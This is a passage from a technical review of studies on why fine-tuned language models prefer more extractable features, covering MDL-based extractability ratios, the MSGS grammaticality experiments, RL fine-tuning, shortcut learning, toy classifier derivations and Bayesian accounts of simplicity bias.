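where MDL (minimum description length) is the number of bits that the online code needs to transmit the feature's labels. Easy features have short codes, so the ratio is above 1 when the target is easier to extract than its competitor. The other factor is evidence, which they measure as the share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the target. The higher the ratio, the less evidence the model should need before it follows the target.

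The two features divide all possible examples into four groups. Here the task is to recognize grammatical sentences, the target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb is singular:

| Group | Agrees with subject (*t*) | Singular noun before verb (*s*) | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | yes | yes | 1 | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. |
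| Spurious only | no | yes | 0 | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| Neither | no | no | 0 | The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. |
| Target only | yes | no | 1 | The piano teachers of the lawyers wound the handyman. |

The training sets contain equal numbers of "both" and "neither" examples, plus a varying share of "spurious only" ones. If that share is 20%, a set of 1,000 sentences has 400 with both features, 400 with neither and 200 with only the spurious one. The target rule then gives the right label for every sentence, and the spurious rule for 80% of them.

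The training sets never include "target only" examples, whereas the inoculation sentences in MSGS include both kinds. Lovering and colleagues left them out partly because real datasets usually need correcting in the other direction, and partly because such sentences can be impossible to write. Because of this omission, the rule "label 1 if both features are present" also fits every training set perfectly.

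### Number sequences

Lovering and colleagues began with artificial data, where they could control every feature. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, to classify sequences of ten numbers. It had no pretraining, so extractability here means how easily this network learns a feature from scratch. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. There were four target features, with these description lengths in kilobits (the examples are shortened):

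| Target feature | Example | MDL(*s*) | MDL(*t*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 5 5 11 12 2 | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Has a repeated number anywhere | 11 12 3 3 2 | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| First number equals the last | 7 2 11 12 7 | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.001 |

Each training set had 200,000 sequences, of which between 0% and 50% had only the spurious feature. When the target feature was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training set (200 sequences) contradicted the spurious rule. When the target feature was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept making errors even when a large part of the training set contradicted the rule.

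This fits the hypothesis, but it mostly compares one easy feature with three very hard ones. No ratio falls between 0.002 and 1.26, and Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that more features with a wider spread would make the result more solid. The description lengths for the last two features are also odd, because they exceed the 200 kilobits needed to send 200,000 yes-or-no labels without any classifier. This happens because the network overfits the small early blocks and then predicts the next block badly.

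### Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

The main experiment used pretrained models and 20 pairs of features. In every pair, the target feature was whether a sentence obeys a rule of English grammar. Seven pairs concerned subject-verb agreement. Four concerned negative polarity items, words like "ever" that need a suitable context, so "No girl ever played" is acceptable and "A girl ever played" is not. The other nine concerned filler-gap dependencies, in which a question word lets a verb appear without its object, so "I know what you recognized" is acceptable and "I know that you recognized" is not.

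The spurious features included sentence length, the presence of certain words, the tense of the verb and whether nouns were singular. Training began with 2,000 generated sentences, and the share with only the spurious feature again ranged from 0% to 50%. These are some of the description lengths for BERT, in bits:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(*t*) | MDL(*s*) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
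| Agreement with the subject | Agreement with the nearest noun | 113 | 305 | 2.70 |
| Filler-gap dependency | Certain words are present | 223 | 297 | 1.33 |
| Agreement with the subject | Singular noun before the verb | 93 | 77 | 0.83 |
| Negative polarity | "No" or "not" is present | 225 | 46 | 0.20 |
| Filler-gap dependency | The sentence is longer | 443 | 28 | 0.06 |

In the first row, the feature that depends on sentence structure is easier to extract. BERT learns to detect agreement with the subject from less data than it needs to detect agreement with the noun right before the verb.

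For each pair, Lovering and colleagues averaged the model's F-score, a measure of accuracy, over all the training sets and all three groups of test sentences (both, neither and spurious only). They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between this average and various measures of extractability. It is 1 if the two quantities put the pairs in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Asterisks mark statistically significant values:

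| Model | MDL(*t*) alone | MDL(*s*) alone | Ratio | Difference, MDL(*s*) − MDL(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72* | 0.65* | 0.79* | 0.96* |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80* | 0.83* | 0.81* |
| T5 | −0.91* | 0.04 | 0.57* | 0.73* |
| GPT-2 | −0.56* | 0.55* | 0.73* | 0.78* |
| GloVe | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The ratio predicts the results well for all four pretrained transformers. They tended to follow the target feature when it was the easier one, even if no training sentence contradicted the spurious feature, but needed many sentences that did when the target was much harder. The GloVe model, an LSTM that starts from context-free word vectors, could learn the task for only 11 of the 20 pairs, and for most of those it needed a training set in which half the sentences had only the spurious feature. Its behaviour varied so little that there was not much for the ratio to predict.

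Relative extractability usually predicts preference better than the difficulty of either feature alone because the features compete for the same labels. The target features in the second and fourth rows of the previous table are almost equally hard for BERT to extract (223 and 225 bits). But the competing feature takes only 46 bits for the negative polarity rule, compared with 297 bits in the other case, so the hypothesis predicts that BERT will need much more evidence to learn the negative polarity rule.

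For BERT and GPT-2, a relative measure clearly predicts preference better than the difficulty of either feature alone. For RoBERTa, the ratio is hardly better than the difficulty of the spurious feature alone, and for T5, the difficulty of the target feature alone predicts best. The difference between the two difficulties predicts better than the ratio for every transformer except RoBERTa. The data therefore support some comparison of the two features but do not establish that the ratio is the right comparison.

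### From probe scores to forecasts

These results help explain how a model can represent a feature without using it. BERT can learn either feature in a pair when the labels require it, but during fine-tuning an easily extracted feature can keep the model from using a harder one. Lovering and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may not lead a model to use a feature that is still too hard to extract after pretraining, even if a probe can detect it.

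Lovering and colleagues also suggest that a feature is sufficiently encoded if it is as accessible to the model as the surface features of the text, whereas probing studies usually test whether a probe beats some baseline. By their standard, a probe with 97% accuracy on word classes could still indicate a problem if the presence of "the" is much easier to extract. In their experiments, accuracy on the separate features did not predict which one a model would follow, but description length did.

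In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2021) found that description length is a sensitive measure of inductive bias in sequence-to-sequence networks. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) treats probing as a way to measure a representation's inductive bias.

Description length could also help decide between the two explanations for the MSGS models' change in preference. If the ratios stay the same while the preference changes, greater ease of extraction can't be the reason.

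### How much the correlations establish

The main experiment compares existing features without changing how extractable they are. Easily extracted features may differ from others in ways that also affect preference, such as how often they occur in pretraining text. Lovering and colleagues say they have not established a causal relationship. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, to make syntactic features easier to extract before testing its preferences.

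The pairs are also not independent, because they share three grammatical phenomena that differ in difficulty. Even if they were independent, a correlation of 0.57 across 18 pairs would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. For T5, the target takes between 149 and 201 bits in the agreement pairs, and between 245 and 537 bits in all but one of the others. T5's correlation of −0.91 with target difficulty may largely reflect agreement being easier than the other two phenomena.

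A more serious concern is that the predictor resembles the outcome. Ordinary probes leave the model's parameters frozen, but Lovering and colleagues trained the whole model when they computed description length. Since they couldn't generate "target only" sentences for every pair, they measured MDL(*t*) by training the model to distinguish "both" sentences from "spurious only" ones, which it also has to do to perform well in the main experiment. Their description length is therefore closer to a measure of how easily the model learns the distinction during fine-tuning than to a measure of what its activations encode after pretraining.

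The result is still nontrivial despite the overlap, because the ratio indicates whether the model will learn the distinction when the training set has no "spurious only" sentences to force it to. But the overlap means the experiment can't show how well a probe on frozen activations would predict preference.

Lovering and colleagues dropped a pair if the model scored below 90% on either feature alone, which removed two of the 20 pairs for the transformers. With those pairs included, the correlations are slightly higher, at 0.83 for BERT, 0.87 for RoBERTa, 0.67 for T5 and 0.80 for GPT-2, so the exclusion did not create them. The choice of outcome matters more. Lovering and colleagues also used the smallest share of "spurious only" examples that gave nearly perfect test performance. Correlations with this outcome are negative because easier targets need a smaller share of these examples. The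 correlation for GPT-2 shrank to −0.29 and was no longer significant, while those for the other three transformers were still significant, between −0.55 and −0.79.

Finally, a model counts as "using" a feature if its labels merely agree with that feature on the test sentences, and the language experiment has no test sentences with only the target feature. A model that required both features would therefore get a perfect score. The number experiment did include target-only sequences, and networks there learned to label sequences with both features correctly but did not always succeed on those with only the target. High scores in the language experiment thus show that a model has stopped relying on the spurious feature alone, but not that it ignores the spurious feature.

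A probe applied after fine-tuning can be a poor guide to what the model relies on. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied versions of BERT trained to avoid known shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. The debiasing methods use a weaker model to identify examples that the shortcut solves, then reduce those examples' influence on the main model.

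Mendelson and Belinkov froze each model and measured how far a linear probe could compress the labels for this word-overlap shortcut. The compression factor was 1.9 for pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and up to 4.9 after debiasing. The debiased models relied less on the shortcut, but it was easier to extract from their representations, perhaps because a model has to detect the misleading cases to treat them differently. This result limits when researchers can use a probe to predict behaviour, but it doesn't contradict Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before fine-tuning on the task.

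### Fine-tuning with rewards

Developers also fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, which gives the model a numerical reward for each text it generates and makes high-reward text more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the same hypothesis applies to this kind of training. They used the smallest GPT-2, which already had some training on film reviews, and gave it the opening words of a review to continue. A second model scored how positive the text was. GPT-2 earned a high reward for positive text if the opening had the target feature, and for negative text if it did not.

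The researchers added the features to the openings themselves. In one task, the target was a high rating and the spurious feature was the word "review". An opening with both might begin "8/10 review:", one with only the target "8/10:", one with only the spurious feature "3/10 review:" and one with neither "3/10:". As before, the training data never included openings with only the target. The last column gives the share of "spurious only" openings in training that the model needed to earn high rewards on new openings of that kind:

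| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(*s*) | MDL(*t*) | Ratio | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "a" at the start | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, after the hash sign if both occur | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | None |
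| Dollar sign, before the hash sign if both occur | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | None |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | None |

The order matches the hypothesis exactly, but the uncertainty in the ratios (about 0.05 each) makes the ranking of the "review" and "film" tasks unreliable. Cruz and colleagues also found that, when the training data contained no evidence against the spurious feature, rewards on openings with only one of the two features rose with the ratio. They call the correlations statistically significant but present them as fitted curves, without coefficients.

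The 50% in the top row probably doesn't show that the model learned to count spaces. With that much evidence, its reward fell sharply on openings with both features. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text whatever the opening. This strategy earns high rewards on "spurious only" openings, which call for negative text, so a model can seem to reject the spurious feature without having learned the target.

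Results on "target only" openings were also mixed. In the rating task, more evidence against the word "review" led to higher rewards, as the hypothesis predicts. In most other tasks, such evidence did not reliably teach the model to respond to the target alone. One explanation Cruz and colleagues offer is that the model learned a separate response for each of the three groups it had seen and had no basis for responding to the fourth.

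They got similar results when they rewarded the model according to the toxicity of its text, and when they used GPT-2 large. For GPT-2 large, hardware limits led them to reuse the description lengths from the smallest model. They also excluded runs in which the model failed to earn high rewards on openings with neither feature. They consider this realistic because developers usually discard failed runs, but it means the findings apply only to successful runs.

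With the same four target features, a small transformer trained on sequences of digits gave ratios of 1.01, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.29, which are more evenly spread than the LSTM's. When 10% of the training data contradicted the spurious feature, the transformer scored above 0.9 out of 1 on the easiest target, but it never scored high on the hardest target when only one of the features was present.

### Changing extractability directly

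Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) changed how extractable a feature is while keeping the task the same, which neither of these studies does. Their paper, *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, examines why multilingual models sometimes know a fact in one language but get it wrong in another. They trained transformers with about 2 million parameters from scratch on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. They wrote the facts in two artificial languages, which used different sets of random words but the same names, cities and years. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. They then tested whether a model could recall a fact in the language it had not seen it in.

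Language is the spurious feature here. The person and the type of fact determine the answer, but the language also helps predict it, just as Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do. All the models recalled more than 99% of facts in the original language, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Early in training, the models that did poorly came to represent examples in the same language more similarly than examples of the same fact.

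Blum and colleagues first varied informativeness, which is how well the language predicts the answer. They added the same new facts to two copies of a dataset. In the first copy, they distributed the facts so that each city and year appeared equally often in both languages. In the second, they put each fact in whichever language already mentioned its city or year more often. Models trained on the second copy were worse at recalling facts across languages. Informativeness plays a similar role to evidence in the earlier experiments, because a spurious feature predicts the answer less well when more examples contradict it.

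They then varied how easily the model could extract the language of a text. With a word-level tokenizer, almost every token reveals the language, because the two languages share only names, cities and years. With a character-level tokenizer, the model has to combine many tokens to identify the language. Cross-language recall was better with the character-level tokenizer. It got worse again when the researchers wrote one language in capital letters, which made the languages easy to distinguish without changing the tokenizer or the facts.

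The comparison between lower-case and capital letters is the best evidence in these studies that extractability has a causal effect. But capital letters also remove the characters that the two languages share, and shared characters might help a model transfer facts for reasons other than extractability. The experiment also concerns what models learn in pretraining, whereas Lovering and colleagues studied the choice a pretrained model makes when it learns a new task. Blum and colleagues changed extractability without measuring description length, so their results support the general idea but don't test the ratio.

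### Evidence from larger models

Blum and colleagues also examined four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each model, they measured the correlation between how many tokens a language shares with English and how consistently the model answers factual questions in the two languages. The correlation averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85. They would expect this if shared tokens make the language harder to identify. But languages that share many tokens with English may also be more closely related to it or better represented in the training data, so the correlation is much weaker evidence than the experiments on small models.

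*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal et al., 2025) tested the effect of evidence with three methods of fine-tuning large language models. One method trains on example answers, and the other two, DPO and KTO, train on judgements of which answers are better. Performance often fell, but not always, when the rate of spurious correlation in the training data rose from 10% to 90%. DPO and KTO were sometimes more robust than the first method on mathematical reasoning.

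In the tasks that were not harmed, the intended feature may have been easy to extract, but testing this would require description lengths for both features. No published work appears to test the ratio in models much larger than those Lovering and colleagues used.

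## Why training favours the easier of two sufficient features

Lovering and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tend to follow whichever feature is easier to extract, but their correlations don't explain why. A two-input classifier, small enough to solve by hand, suggests one reason.

### A classifier with two inputs

This classifier is an illustration and not a model of BERT. Suppose a pretrained network turns each sentence into two numbers,

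**x** = (*a*<sub>L</sub>*z*<sub>L</sub>, *a*<sub>S</sub>*z*<sub>S</sub>).

Here *z*<sub>L</sub> is +1 if the sentence has the linguistic feature (say, an adjective) and −1 if it doesn't, and *z*<sub>S</sub> encodes the surface feature (say, the word "the") in the same way. The positive constants *a*<sub>L</sub> and *a*<sub>S</sub> are the sizes of the two features in the representation. The label *y* is also +1 or −1. The training set is ambiguous, so *z*<sub>L</sub> = *z*<sub>S</sub> = *y* in every example.

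The classifier multiplies the two numbers by weights *w*<sub>L</sub> and *w*<sub>S</sub>, adds the results, and predicts the sign of the total. If training brings the total to exactly *y* on every example, the weights satisfy

*w*<sub>L</sub>*a*<sub>L</sub> + *w*<sub>S</sub>*a*<sub>S</sub> = 1.

One equation can't determine two weights. The solution (1/*a*<sub>L</sub>, 0) ignores "the", the solution (0, 1/*a*<sub>S</sub>) ignores adjectives, and infinitely many others mix the two. But gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches only one of them from a start at zero. Each step adds a multiple of *y***x** to the weights, and *y***x** is (*a*<sub>L</sub>, *a*<sub>S</sub>) for every training example. The weights therefore stay in proportion to (*a*<sub>L</sub>, *a*<sub>S</sub>) and end at

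**w** = (*a*<sub>L</sub>, *a*<sub>S</sub>) / (*a*<sub>L</sub>² + *a*<sub>S</sub>²).

This is also the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest weights. A disambiguating sentence with an adjective but no "the" then gets the score

(*a*<sub>L</sub>² − *a*<sub>S</sub>²) / (*a*<sub>L</sub>² + *a*<sub>S</sub>²).

The sizes are squared because each one counts twice, once when the classifier learns the weight and again when it applies it. With *a*<sub>L</sub> = 1 and *a*<sub>S</sub> = 2 the score is −0.6, so the classifier follows "the". A probe could still recover the adjective feature perfectly from the sign of the first number. If more pretraining raised *a*<sub>L</sub> to 3, the score would be 5/13, or about 0.38, and the preference would flip. Probe accuracy would be 100% both before and after. (These scores are the classifier's raw output. Its linguistic bias score would be −1 in the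 first case and 1 in the second.)

### Adding disambiguating examples

Now let a share *e* of the training examples be disambiguating, with *z*<sub>L</sub> = *y* and *z*<sub>S</sub> = −*y*. At the start, with both weights at zero, the usual logistic loss gives every example the same influence. The first step therefore moves the weights in the direction of the average of *y***x**, which is (*a*<sub>L</sub>, (1 − 2*e*)*a*<sub>S</sub>). After this step the classifier follows the linguistic feature only if

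*a*<sub>L</sub>² > (1 − 2*e*)*a*<sub>S</sub>².

For *a*<sub>L</sub> = 1 and *a*<sub>S</sub> = 2, this requires *e* to exceed 0.375, so more than a third of the training set would have to contradict the surface rule.

Further training changes the result. Once the classifier is confident about the ambiguous examples, they have little influence on the weights, and its mistakes on the disambiguating ones take over. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this process ends when a linear classifier can get every training label right. The weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution, which keeps the example closest to the decision boundary as far from it as possible. For the toy classifier, that means finding the smallest weights with

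*w*<sub>L</sub>*a*<sub>L</sub> + *w*<sub>S</sub>*a*<sub>S</sub> ≥ 1 and *w*<sub>L</sub>*a*<sub>L</sub> − *w*<sub>S</sub>*a*<sub>S</sub> ≥ 1.

Any weight on "the" makes one condition easier to meet and the other harder, so the solution is (1/*a*<sub>L</sub>, 0). The fully trained classifier therefore gives no weight to "the" for any *e* above 0.

Gradient descent converges very slowly here. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives the rate as 1/log *t* after *t* steps. With *e* = 1% and a learning rate of 0.1, the toy classifier labels 99% of its training examples correctly after one step, but takes roughly 1,400 steps to switch to the linguistic rule. Two researchers using the same representation and data would therefore report opposite preferences if one stopped training after 100 steps and the other after 10,000.

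The flip at any *e* above 0 also assumes that the classifier can't memorize the exceptions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) points out that fitting a small minority of examples takes smaller weights than fitting the whole dataset, and calls this gap a geometric skew. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the spurious feature for the majority and memorizing the exceptions.

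The toy example shows the effect if each training sentence has one extra input of size 10 that is zero for every other sentence, much as an unusual combination of words might identify it. With 10,000 training sentences, the maximum-margin classifier now follows "the" until 19 of them contradict it. The 19 depends on the arbitrary choice of 10, so its closeness to the numbers in MSGS is a coincidence. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) proves a related result for a linear task in which one feature determines every label. The maximum-margin solution still depends more on the shortcut than on that feature, even when the model has no more parameters than examples.

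### Decodability before training

The toy model assumes the sizes of the two features. In a real network, the closest equivalent to a feature's size is how easily a probe can read that feature before training on the task begins. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) tested whether this predicts which feature the trained network relies on. The evidence comes from images and synthetic data, and the networks had no pretraining.

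Hermann and Lampinen generated pictures of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. In two standard image networks with random parameters, linear probes recovered colour best, then shape, then texture. They then trained the networks on labels that two of the features each predicted perfectly. The trained networks still represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. The less strongly represented of the two predictive features was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label. These comparisons measure representation after training, and Hermann and Lampinen did not test the networks on images where the two features pointed to different labels.

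A second experiment directly tested which features a network relied on, using lists of 32 binary inputs. Half of each list carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried a hard one that required an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Even when the easy feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature agreed 90% of the time, the network relied more on the easy one. Relying on the easy feature, which it could learn sooner, made the network less accurate on the training labels.

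The hard feature was reliably decodable only when the network used it. Pretrained language models differ because they represent many features that a given task never rewards. The comparable prediction for these models is that decodability after pretraining and before fine-tuning determines the preference. Lovering and colleagues measured something close to this.

### Predictivity and availability

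A feature can win because it predicts the labels better or because the network can extract it more easily. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated these two causes, again with synthetic data and images. A feature's predictivity is the probability that it agrees with the label,

ρ<sub>*i*</sub> = Pr(*y* = sign(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>)).

A feature's availability is whatever makes a model more likely to use it than its predictivity would justify. The experiments varied availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies a feature by a constant α<sub>*i*</sub>, like the sizes in the toy example. Nesting passes the feature through layers of a random network, so a model has to undo more transformations to recover it.

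For each example, they drew two noisy values centred on +μ<sub>*i*</sub> or −μ<sub>*i*</sub> according to the label, with a larger μ<sub>*i*</sub> for a more predictive feature. One value represented the core feature, with predictivity 0.9, and the other represented the shortcut, which was more available but no more predictive. They multiplied each value by its α<sub>*i*</sub>, placed both in a list of 100 numbers, and trained an eight-layer network on 3,200 such lists. Some reliance on the shortcut is rational because it carries information about the label, so they defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the statistically optimal classifier.

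When the features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. At a ratio of 64 to 1 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks were more biased. Networks also preferred features with less nesting.

Linear networks, by contrast, were relatively unbiased, unlike the toy model, because the data differ. In the experiment, the two features are noisy and err on different examples, so one weighting predicts the labels best, and a linear model can find it by giving the amplified feature a smaller weight. In the toy model, the features always agree in training, so the labels don't determine how to weight them, and the features' sizes do instead. The features also always agree in MSGS training data without inoculation.

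Hermann and colleagues also offer a proof that linear networks are unbiased, but it doesn't rule out a preference for the more amplified feature. They approximate a very wide network with one hidden layer using a fixed function called a kernel, and measure how the direction of its prediction changes when one feature is rescaled. The linear kernel can produce only one direction, so rescaling can't change it and the measured sensitivity is zero for both features. That direction still weights each feature by the square of its amplification, as in the toy model.

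For ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs, the sensitivities do differ. With amplifications *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, the bias favours the more available feature when

(*a*<sub>1</sub>²μ<sub>1</sub>² − *a*<sub>2</sub>²μ<sub>2</sub>²)(*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>) > 0.

If the features are equally predictive, this holds whenever *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> differ. The derivation assumes little noise and approximates the ReLU kernel with a quadratic, and the difference appears only in the ninth derivative. The derivation therefore gives the direction of the bias but not a practical estimate of its size.

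The experiment closest to fine-tuning used photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues froze an image network pretrained on a large set of labelled photographs, and trained only a new output layer to classify the birds. When the bird and background didn't match, the classifier got more birds right if the researchers had enlarged the birds or blurred or masked the backgrounds in the training images. Availability therefore affects preference in at least one kind of pretrained network. A language version of the experiment would change how prominent "the" is in the input without changing how well it predicts the label.

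### How an easy feature slows a harder one

Availability describes the outcome of training. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies what happens during training, mainly in small networks trained on lists of +1s and −1s. In its simplest task, the core feature is the product of several inputs and always gives the label. The spurious feature is the product of fewer, different inputs and matches the label in a fraction λ of the examples, so 1 − λ corresponds to *e* in the toy.

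A product of more inputs is harder to learn because the first gradient carries less information about it. Write *G*<sub>s</sub> and *G*<sub>c</sub> for the strength of that initial signal when each feature fully determines the label. In a list of *n* inputs, each additional input in the product divides the signal by about √*n*. Qiu and colleagues' formulas then imply that the spurious feature has the stronger initial pull when

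(1 − 2*e*)*G*<sub>s</sub> > *G*<sub>c</sub>.

This is the toy model's condition for the first step, with signal strength in place of squared size. These features are nonlinear, so the agreement means the toy model's result doesn't depend on having only two weights.

Once the network has learned the spurious feature, it gets most labels right, which leaves less error to drive further learning. Qiu and colleagues calculate that the gradient towards the core feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of what it would be without the correlation, which is 36% when λ is 0.9 and 4% when λ is 0.99. In their experiments, the time needed to learn the core feature hardly changed until λ passed a threshold, then increased sharply. Even at 0.99 the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, as the toy model predicts for long training without memorization. But these networks received new examples throughout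 training. With limited data, the delay led to worse final performance, and fine-tuning on 10,000 sentences is closer to that case.

Learning the core feature did not erase the spurious one. Separate groups of neurons came to handle the two features, and when λ was high the spurious group kept its weights. One reason is the shape of the loss function. Before the network learns the core feature, the loss at λ = 0.9 is lowest when the spurious feature contributes log 9, or 2.2, to the classifier's output. As confidence in the core feature grows without limit, this optimal contribution falls only to half of that, 1.1. (Qiu and colleagues give the limit as zero, but minimizing their formula gives one half of log(λ/(1 − λ)).) The spurious feature accounts for a shrinking proportion of the output, but its contribution never reaches zero.

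However, networks learned core and spurious features at the same time on a task with "staircase" functions, in which the simple parts of a feature help the network learn the complex parts. Debiasing methods failed on this task when they relied on stopping training early to find the examples a shortcut gets wrong.

### Features that differ in size after learning

A network might learn two features equally well and still represent one much more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs, so the two never competed for a label. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether, among four other inputs, an odd number were 1. The networks reached perfect test accuracy on both. But according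 to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one about 5%.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in many ways. It may spread the hard feature over several partial computations, and a measure of the feature itself misses some of them. Together the two causes explained most of the gap.

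The researchers then trained new classifiers on these representations, using labels that the two features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers strongly preferred the easy one. This matches the toy model's result, but in networks that learned their own representations. For balanced yes-or-no features, variance is proportional to squared size, so variance shares of 50% and 5% would give a score of (5 − 50)/(5 + 50), or about −0.8, in the toy model.

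If the same holds in language models, the share of variance a feature explains should predict whether the model prefers it, even when probes decode every feature perfectly. *Beyond Decodability* used an encoding probe and found that lexical features explain more variance in BERT than syntactic ones do. This is consistent with a preference for surface features, but nobody appears to have compared such shares with MSGS scores.

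However, the feature that is easier to learn isn't always the larger one in a model's representations. In one experiment, ResNet image networks learned colour before shape but represented shape more strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers to classify generated English sentences. Sentence structure accounted for the most variance in the encoder, but the identity of particular nouns accounted for the most near the output, where features with more possible values also took up more variance. A linguistic feature may therefore be large in one part of a model and small in another, so the prediction depends on which layer feeds the new classifier.

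### Preference as prior odds

Networks tend to learn simple functions, which researchers call simplicity bias. One proposed explanation, which Hermann and Lampinen cite, is that far more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complex ones. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) gives evidence of the bias from the order of learning. A transformer trained on strings of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s first learned one of the two rules that define this language, and only later learned both.

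Simplicity bias can also be described without mentioning gradients, as a prior probability. In Bayesian terms, a learner begins with odds between two rules and multiplies them by the strength of the evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × Pr(labels | linguistic rule) / Pr(labels | surface rule).

Ambiguous examples are equally probable under both rules, so they don't change the odds set by pretraining. Suppose that under each rule a label is wrong with probability ε. A disambiguating example with the linguistic label then multiplies the odds in favour of the linguistic rule by (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 10%, that factor is 9, and seven such examples are enough to overcome prior odds of a million to one against the rule.

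On this reading, the inoculation experiments compare models' prior odds. A model pretrained on 1 billion words needs fewer inoculation sentences than one pretrained on 100 million because it starts with better odds for linguistic rules. The actual odds can't be calculated, because nobody knows ε. If a model needs ten sentences to reach even odds, its prior odds against the linguistic rule were about 3.5 billion to one if ε is 10%, but only 58 to one if ε is 40%.

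The prior needs independent support, or it merely redescribes the preference. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) tries to provide that support for transformers that favour a structural rule over a linear one. It compares grammars that generate the data according to each rule, calculating each grammar's posterior probability from its simplicity and its fit to the data. It reports some evidence that the structural grammar is the simpler explanation, although the linear rule looks simpler. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) objects that this doesn't explain why transformers learn the linear rule first, or why separate runs on the same data end with different rules. It proposes that the composition of the training data determines which rule is simpler for the model.

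Meta-learning trains networks on many small tasks so that they learn new ones quickly. If this training gives them a prior, networks trained on complex tasks should generalize worse to simple ones. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) tested this with 5,000 artificial languages of varying complexity and concluded that the networks acquire reusable mechanisms rather than a prior. Pretraining might similarly teach a language model how to find the main verb without giving it a general expectation that main verbs matter.

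### Where the two accounts disagree

In the simplest toy, the two accounts are equivalent. If the weights have independent normal priors with mean zero and equal variance, then the average of all the weights that fit the ambiguous data exactly is the minimum-norm solution. A larger feature has better prior odds because it can fit the labels with smaller weights. The accounts come apart over how training proceeds:

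| Change to fine-tuning | Prediction from gradient descent | Prediction from prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| More ambiguous examples, same number of disambiguating ones | The surface rule lasts for more training steps | No change |
| More passes over the same partly disambiguated data | The model may switch to the linguistic rule | No change |
| A larger linguistic feature in the activations, with the same information | The model moves towards the linguistic rule | No change, unless the prior depends on size |

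The MSGS results don't settle the first row because every training set had 10,000 examples, so the number and share of inoculation sentences always rose together. An experiment with 30 inoculation sentences among 1,000 examples and then among 100,000 would separate them. For the second row, researchers could save the classifier at intervals during fine-tuning and compute the linguistic bias score of each saved version. For the third, they could rescale one direction in a pretrained model's frozen activations before training a new layer. No published study appears to have run any of these tests on a pretrained language model with two competing features.

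The closest Bayesian result for transformers concerns sequences from Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes how a transformer can choose that number based on the sequence it is given. Each candidate number is scored by its fit minus a penalty for complexity, so a smaller number scores higher when it fits as well as a larger one. When the larger number is correct, its advantage in fit grows in proportion to the length of the sequence and eventually outweighs its extra penalty. But the transformer makes this choice while reading its input, without any change to its parameters, and the data are synthetic.

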